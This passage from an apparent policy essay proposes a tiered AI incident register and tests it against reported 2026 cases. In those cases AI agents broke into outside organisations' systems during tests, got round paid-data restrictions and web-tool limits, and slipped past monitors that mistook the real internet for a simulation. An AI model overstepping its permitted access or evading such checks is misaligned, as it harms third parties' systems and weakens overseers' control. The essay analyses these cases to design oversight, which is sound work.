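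A 24-hour deadline would have saved only about two days. Anthropic found its first three break-ins on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday, whereas a Tier 1 report would have been due on the Saturday. The earliest of those break-ins had by then gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January break-in went unnoticed for at least six. The first H5N5 patient's case also had a long delay before diagnosis and a short one afterwards.

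OpenAI's announcement helped shorten the delay. Anthropic started its search two days later and found three cases in a day. The victims did not shorten the delay. A victim's own logs should in principle reveal a break-in, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

The register should therefore include a duty to search. After the first report of a new kind of Tier 1 event, the authority would alert every large developer, and each would have 14 days to check its own records and report the result, even if it found nothing. This duty would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

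### What the incidents reveal about the definitions

Even firm definitions don't settle how to count incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation. If every outside system that ran Claude's software also counted, the total would be at least 18. It is probably best to count one case per affected organisation, since each has to secure its own systems, and to link cases that involve the same model.

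The incidents also support leaving causes out of the definitions. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly been misled about where they were. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and studied the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them justify carrying on. If the entry had covered only misaligned behaviour, Anthropic could honestly have left the incidents out in July but would have had to report them in September.

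Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which appeared on 9 October, shows where the break-in definition is too broad. It describes four kinds of behaviour, which Anthropic considers much less serious than the break-ins:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. This belongs in Tier 1 if the server was somebody else's.
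- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. This goes through the open test.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Read literally, the definition puts this in Tier 1 too.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. This would not be reportable as a break-in, because Claude entered nobody's system.

An urgent call about an unpaid fee would waste time. A narrower definition could require the agent to take control of a system or obtain passwords or personal data from it. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would still meet that definition.

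Another case tests the entry on stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the incident within 90 minutes.

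The contractors could use the model but never had a copy, so the developer could cut them off, which it could not do to someone who had stolen the weights. That difference justifies putting the case in Tier 2. It is less clear whether the case passes the Tier 2 test. The access was unintended, which counts as one yes, but a second yes depends on whether several contractors using one flaw count as a repeated failure. A company that preferred not to report could argue that they don't.

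### How the list would change

Anyone, including users, journalists and employees of AI companies, could nominate an entry by explaining in writing how it meets the criteria. The authority would have 60 days to accept a nomination for scoring or publish its reasons for refusing.

A panel would score the accepted nominations once a year, and new entries would take effect three months later. The panel would include an engineer who can read system logs and somebody who handles incident reports, in place of CDNA's laboratory expert and public health officer. Companies could give evidence but not vote. CDNA planned to collect the scores from all its assessments so it could review the criteria after two years. An AI authority would need such a review even more, because its thresholds would begin as guesses.

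In an emergency, the head of the authority could add an entry immediately. The entry would expire after six months unless the panel scored it and voted to keep it.

Ordinary entries would expire after three years unless the panel rescored them. A lack of reports would not count against a Tier 1 entry, for the same reason that smallpox remains on disease lists. An entry would move to the periodic counts if it produced many reports and the authority acted on almost none of them. CDNA's first criterion similarly gives only one point to a disease whose reports merely describe trends.

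To test this procedure on the break-ins, suppose that Tier 1 had contained only the other three entries on 1 July 2026. The open test would still have covered the break-ins that Anthropic found that month, because they were unintended, had happened more than once and required the victims to secure their systems.

An emergency entry would have come next. Recent emergency disease listings in Australia, England and St Helena took one to three weeks. At that speed, an entry prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would have taken effect between 28 July and 11 August. That would have been too late for Anthropic's first three cases and possibly for Meta's, but in time for Google's case if it came to light in September. The emergency entry would have expired around the end of January 2027. By then the panel would have had the October cases and could have adopted the narrower definition.

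An annual procedure alone would have been far too slow. Under the US schedule for updating the list of notifiable diseases, a proposal to list break-ins would have missed the spring 2026 deadline and taken effect in January 2028.

The new entry would have made little difference to Anthropic, which published its first three cases six days after finding them, within the seven-day limit of the open test. It would matter more for a company that didn't want to disclose, because the company could less easily argue that a listed event didn't have to be reported.

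### Objections to a fixed list

AI changes quickly, so critics could reasonably say that a yearly list will always be out of date. The break-ins partly support this: nobody outside the developers had reason to list them at the start of 2026, and by September at least four developers had disclosed one. But the entries describe events rather than technologies. "Somebody copies the weights" will mean the same thing for next year's models, whereas a threshold based on computing power may not. The open test and emergency entries cover the time between revisions, though no list or test would catch a harm that nobody yet recognises as one.

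Companies may also read "permission" as generously as they can and leave an event unreported because it falls just outside an entry on the list. The open test reduces the benefit of doing so, since an event that escapes Tier 1 still has to pass through four broader questions. The authority could also publish rulings on borderline cases, such as the data behind a fee. Broad wording invites the same behaviour, and a term like "serious harm" leaves more room for argument than "permission" does.

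Over-reporting is a more practical problem, and Anthropic's second search gives an idea of its scale. The company scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious, so an authority that received every flag would get about 2.3 million flagged records for each serious incident.

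The duty to report should therefore begin only after a company has reviewed what its software flagged. The law would also need a time limit for the review, or a company could avoid reporting by never doing it. Automated review can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the break-ins, they missed the one by Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to mistake the real internet for a simulation.

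Tier 1 would be manageable. The break-ins disclosed in 2026 would have produced perhaps ten reports, which a small team could handle even at weekends. The number of Tier 2 reports is harder to predict. If one fault in a chatbot harmed thousands of people in the same way, the company should send a single report and update it regularly.

Politics would also affect what gets listed. CDNA openly scores public concern, which, according to its guidance, tends to be greater if a disease mainly affects children or has identifiable victims. Without that criterion, the maximum for AI would be 36 points, and the top threshold would scale to 26 × 36/48 = 19.5, or 20 in practice. Stolen weights would score 30, break-ins 26 and deepfakes 21, so all three would still pass. Chatbot deaths would score 19 and fall just short.

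That doesn't make the entry illegitimate, since a public authority has good reason to respond to public concern. But a company or a campaign group could change the result with a well-timed publicity effort. Publishing the scores would make it clear when concern had decided the result. It would do less to counter pressure on ministers, who can refuse an entry whatever its score, or to stop governments from exempting their own use of AI. In the British test, a government body ran the agent, which shows why governments should not be exempt from the Tier 1 duty.

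### A single broad definition instead

A legislature could skip the register and simply require companies to report any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes serious harm. That rule and the register give different results for most of the cases above.

| Event | Draft register | One harm-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights that nobody has used yet | Report within 24 hours | No report |
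| Break-ins during tests | Report within 24 hours | Depends on whether exposed data is serious harm |
| Contractors' use of a restricted model | Open to argument | No report unless someone misused it |
| False tip to police | Report within seven days | No report |
| Suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Report within seven days if it passes the test | Report if the company accepts that the chatbot contributed |
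| Millions of sexualised images | One report, then periodic counts | Depends on whether the images count together |
| A serious harm of a kind nobody foresaw | Report if it passes the open test | Report |

The broad definition fits in a sentence, needs no panel and never goes out of date. It also does slightly better in the last row, because an unforeseen harm could be serious and still get only one yes in the open test. An authority could correct the open test by making any death that an AI system clearly caused reportable on its own.

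Its main weakness is timing, because most of the events in the table were warnings. It would also produce poor statistics, because a rise in reports might only reflect a change in how companies' lawyers interpret "indirectly" and "serious".

The draft's open test is already a broad definition, so a legislature could combine the two approaches. A new authority with few staff could start with Tier 1, the open test and the duty to search, then add Tier 2 once it had enough reports to write definitions from, and add the periodic counts last. Delaying Tier 2 would do fairly little harm, because the open test applies the same four questions to events that Tier 2 would have listed.
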